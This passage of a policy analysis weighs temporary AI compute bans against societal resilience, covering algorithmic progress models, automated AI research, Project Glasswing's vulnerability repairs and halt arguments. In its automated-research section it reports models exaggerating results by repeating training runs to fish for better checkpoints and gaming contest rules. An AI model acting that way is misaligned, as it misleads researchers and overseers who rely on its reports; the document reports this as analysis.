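C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute, so the factor by which A grows each year is the a of the cost formula. E is the compute spent on experiments. λ describes how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the exponents in earlier sections.)

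Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

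To test the theory, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so A is fixed and only C varies. The theory predicts a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The same slope implies that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, though the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 37.

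This is a reasonable test of the first equation but not of the second, on which the case for compute limits depends, because a finished family of models doesn't show how much experimental compute its developers needed to find their methods. Compute, staff and budgets have all grown together since 2019, so history alone doesn't show which of them led to the discoveries. Ho and Whitfill wrote in November 2025 that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and called for experiments to settle it.

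Even if the second equation is right, a freeze would not stop progress at once. With E held constant, it gives

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is ln(a) at the moment of the freeze. The table shows how long the compute requirement would then take to fall fortyfold. Nobody has a good estimate of β alone, so its two values are illustrations.

| a before the freeze | Years without a freeze | Years with a freeze, β = 0.5 | Years with a freeze, β = 1 |
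|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 35 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 17 |

The delay would be useful in every case. But the second equation leaves out people, and a freeze on compute doesn't stop companies from hiring. In a version that includes them, Whitfill and colleagues give researchers about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. If compute grows fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, as at OpenAI, *a* is about 2.2 in that version. Freezing compute lowers it to 1.35, and it stays there as long as staff numbers keep growing.

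A real treaty would also be looser than the model's freeze. MIRI's thresholds limit the size of each training run, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. An H100 at 40% of its rated speed performs slightly more than 10²² FLOP in a year, so a data centre with 10,000 of them could do about 12,000 runs of nearly that size annually without approval. A limit on the total number of chips would be closer to the model's freeze. The draft lets its council cap yearly chip production, but the purpose is to stop countries from stockpiling chips before they withdraw.

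Compute growth may slow without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed to plan and build the next one. It also warns that compute for experiments may become harder to get.

### Discoveries made with little compute

Individual discoveries give less reason to hope that the fall in cost can be slowed, because some of them came from very small experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's weights, gave a 21% speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that uses tiny models. Gundlach and his co-authors also used tiny models to measure the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and RoseTTAFold's final training run was small.

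These examples don't refute the model, because they leave out the compute used on failed attempts before each success. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs. Gains that depend on scale are also easy to miss in small tests. A limit on compute would therefore probably slow the discoveries that matter most for the largest models, including those in reinforcement learning.

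It would do less to slow savings that appear at small scale, which are the ones a violator with a hidden cluster can use. The public contests to reproduce GPT-2, which use little compute, suggest how fast costs might still fall. At the contests' rate, a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2 a year, a fortyfold fall takes about five to eight years, compared with 1.6 years at the current best guess for general ability. This is a rough guide, since the contestants have also borrowed ideas from companies with far more chips.

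### AI systems as researchers

MIRI's interviews and employment checks are designed for human researchers. *The Closing Window* warns that these measures would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A violator would then not have to recruit any of Luan's 150 experts, and the AI systems would have no employment records to check and could not take up an offer of asylum.

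How much automating AI research would speed up the fall in cost depends on whether progress is limited by experiments or by skilled labour, and so does the effect of a compute freeze. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would mostly wait for results, and limits on compute would work well. If skilled labour is the bottleneck, limits on compute would have little effect and automated research would speed up the fall a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiments are the bottleneck, and they say the model stops applying if AI labour can drive progress without more compute.

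Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI R&D is fully automated, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster than today. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run still more of them. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one standard economic formula, in which labour can only partly replace compute, caps the speed-up at about 30 times, however many automated researchers there are. Even that cap would not help a regulator, because at 30 times the current pace the compute requirement would fall as much in 12 days as it now does in a year.

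A different limit might bind sooner. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' models wrongly let any number of researchers work usefully at the same time. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth no more than one. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and copies of a single model tend to share the same blind spots. What matters, in Trammell's account, is how fast developers improve the tools for dividing and coordinating research:

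- If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

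Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. Even the mildest case would weaken a ban, because a one-time rise in *a* from 3 to 10, without any kind of explosion, halves the time a threshold lasts.

For now, AI seems much better at the engineering in research than at having new ideas. In the fullest test so far, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked two models to invent a post-training method that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, which a hidden cluster of eight chips could supply in 16 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reworking older techniques, and the method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

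Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A violator would have to check all such work by hand, which takes the skilled people that automation was supposed to replace. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. A model that cannot reliably reproduce a method from a paper will not yet be much help to a small group that wants to catch up cheaply.

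Other evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. METR (2026) judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents coped with the engineering but struggled with the rest of the project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements by AI systems saved about 1% each, so it would take around twenty like them to match the saving from Muon.

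But small savings add up, and AI is good at finding them when success is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Fable 5 could beat the best existing solution in a contest to train an image classifier quickly on a single chip, though it also gamed the rules. Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in making their models sound impressive, but Epoch AI found signs of the same trend in the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Contributors merged work that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year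 earlier.

AI has probably started to speed up the fall in cost, mainly by helping skilled people work faster. Owen and Bye expect AI to improve quickly, and say that recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have.

MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. If a model that can do AI research is already in circulation when a ban begins, inspectors would also have to check what people use their models for, which is much harder than detecting training. They could not check this at all on a cluster they had not found. A research ban aimed at people therefore has to start before such a model exists.

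## What a ban achieves if it lasts only for a time

A ban that will eventually fail may still be worth having if people prepare while it lasts. They have from when a capability first appears until those likely to misuse it can afford it. In the earlier example, with *a* at 3, a capability that first costs $100 million comes within a $10,000 budget after about six years, unless somebody publishes or steals a model first.

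### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects the usual conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading, though she accepts that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and that one attack could kill millions. She compares such a policy to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept falling. Eventually, inspectors would have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

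Toner still favors delaying the spread for a while, for instance by having developers keep new models private at first. Forecasting a capability earlier would also lengthen the buffer, because preparation could start sooner. She thinks the buffer for help with pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

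If every developer obeys a possession ban for three years while the cost keeps falling at the same rate, the ban delays the start of the window but not its end. The first violator then needs only about $1.1 million, and $10,000 is still enough in year six, so the window shrinks from six years to three. Governments still have six years to prepare, but for the first three they have no working example of the danger. The ban may also gain time by slowing the research that lowers the cost. It gains more by stopping law-abiding developers from publishing models, which would probably close the window within months.

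### What has to happen in the meantime

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by which stage of an attack they interrupt. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make punishment likely.
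- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. If the files come from an arms manufacturer, it can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer is misled.

Against an attack on the power grid, they suggest better detection of intruders, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals. Toner's examples for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment.

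All this takes time, because somebody has to recognise the danger, choose a response, pay for it, install it widely and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. A government also needs a way to tell whether it is ready. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining what a society should be able to withstand, identifying the capacities it would need, and then designing ways to measure them.

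### What Project Glasswing repaired

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, is the best test so far of how much people can repair in such a window. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced founding members including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

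Outsiders can't count how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public figures.

The figures for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, are public and much less encouraging. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. It was still early, and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic admitted that its reports were adding to the load on an overworked system, and some maintainers had asked it to send them more slowly.

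By 2 November, Mythos Preview and other models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had marked 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed in its ledger.

The 217 fixes are 4% of the 5,087 disclosed flaws. A review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), instead compares them with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure". That is unfair, because maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or 12%. The count of 217 is probably too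 low, since VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Even with 629 patches, seven out of eight disclosed flaws had no confirmed repair.

The head start had ended by then, because anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3, a nearly equal model, since late August. On 8 September the ledger recorded 202 fixes. By the higher figure, maintainers have patched about 80 flaws a month since April, and at that pace they would need more than four years to patch the rest. This crude projection suggests that a longer delay would help mainly if somebody also paid for more people to make repairs.

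Organisations that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source repairs involve more people, because someone must confirm each flaw, write to the maintainer and wait for a patch, which users then have to install. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports.

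Other people are finding the same flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings that the ledger marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. A flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027 the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw. Some serious flaws have already passed the old deadline without a public report. Software in critical infrastructure can take longer to fix, and Anthropic will agree separate timetables for it.

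So far the unrepaired flaws seem to have caused little visible damage. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced. Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence of safety, since attackers seldom reveal their tools and five or six weeks is a short time.

It is also uncertain how much the restriction contributed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. If Schneier is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and the defenders' head start was smaller than it looked.

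### Whether stronger models can protect against cheap ones

The same money buys a more capable model each year, and this performance effect may allow a more lasting defence. By the time a criminal can afford a copy of an old model, a rich company has a better one and can use it to protect everyone else. Heim and Pilz think this could work for software, where the stronger model might find flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. The richer side can also run more copies of its model at higher speed.

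Software defenders also have deeper access than attackers to the systems they test, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Automatic testing tools called fuzzers are a precedent. They have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, including attackers, they became standard tools for defence.

Glasswing shows the limits of this defence, however. A better model finds more flaws, but volunteers have no more time to repair them, and hospitals may still keep old computers. Publishing a repair can also reveal where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. The stronger model protects people only if repairs are made and installed before attackers can exploit the flaws.

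The argument is weaker for biology, where Heim and Pilz think the attacker may have a large advantage. A stronger model might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. A stronger model also may not help against one that acts outside anyone's control, because developers who cannot control the weaker model have little reason to trust a stronger one to contain it.

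A possession ban complicates this defence even for software. Companies that obey a ban on models that can hack would have none to defend with, so a violator might have the strongest one. Such a ban would have made Glasswing illegal. Governments could exempt a few trusted defenders, but then others could steal the weights or train their own models on the outputs. A strict ban therefore seems better suited to pathogen design than to hacking. Governments can stockpile masks and screen DNA orders without a model that designs pathogens, whereas a defender's best tool for finding software flaws is often the same kind of model that an attacker wants. Older models would still help defenders, since many can find large numbers of ordinary flaws.

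### Limits other than the cost of training

Someone with a dangerous model may still be unable to do much harm with it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss several obstacles in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can, for example, track dangerous materials and hire trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Such measures work whether the attacker used AI or a textbook, and cheaper training does not weaken them. But better AI guidance could make up for some missing skill, so these measures may become less effective.

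For hacking, the main remaining cost is running the model, which matters most to someone attacking many targets. At the $46 that GLM-5.2 cost per attempt on AISI's simulated networks, ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000, more than most criminals could pay. But if the price falls fivefold a year, the same campaign would cost about $18,000 two years later. A large company could buy far more computing for defence, while a school or small business might struggle to pay for any. Running costs therefore protect against mass attacks for a while, but hardly at all against a single attack on a chosen victim.

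### Resilience first, or a halt

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should prioritise resilience over stopping the spread of AI capabilities. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. To prevent the spread, a government would have to license models and restrict the publication of weights, and might have to do something similar for the next powerful technology. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the system, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences in the meantime.

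The main precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the early internet. When worms began to spread between computers, software makers improved their browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to the network. The essay acknowledges that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. It also acknowledges that governments have invested little in resilience, which requires many agencies and organisations to act together, whereas a government's executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own.

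That concession weakens the case for relying on resilience alone, because a plan that needs competent government may fail for the same reasons as before. The essay's estimate that controls on AI gain at most a few months also assumes that developers can still publish capable models.

Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that resilience "must become central", and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In practice, their view is close to Toner's, which also combines a short delay with a great deal of preparation.

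Advocates of a halt reply that for some capabilities even one failure would be unacceptable. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, is meant to prevent human extinction, after which nobody could learn from the mistake and adapt. Suppose 1,000 groups could build a system that dangerous, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63%. Defences that stopped nine attempts out of ten would cut it to about 10%, but over ten years the chance would again reach 63%. Defences that effective would be a great success against ordinary cybercrime, but they would only delay a likely extinction, as a temporary ban does.

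On this view, a halt to superintelligence helps only if researchers learn to control such systems before the halt ends. Toner partly agrees. Her case for adaptation concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that take over on their own.

Nobody knows how long the safety research would take, so even a short halt has some chance of being enough. If the time needed were equally likely to be anything up to 20 years, a five-year halt would have a one in four chance of lasting long enough, and a ten-year halt one in two. Those odds assume safety research continues at full speed. A treaty that restricts new training methods and large training runs could slow some of it, because researchers would have fewer new models to study. A temporary ban on pathogen design depends less on lasting until the work is finished, since every extra year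 of vaccine development and stockpiling could save lives even if the preparations are incomplete when the ban fails.
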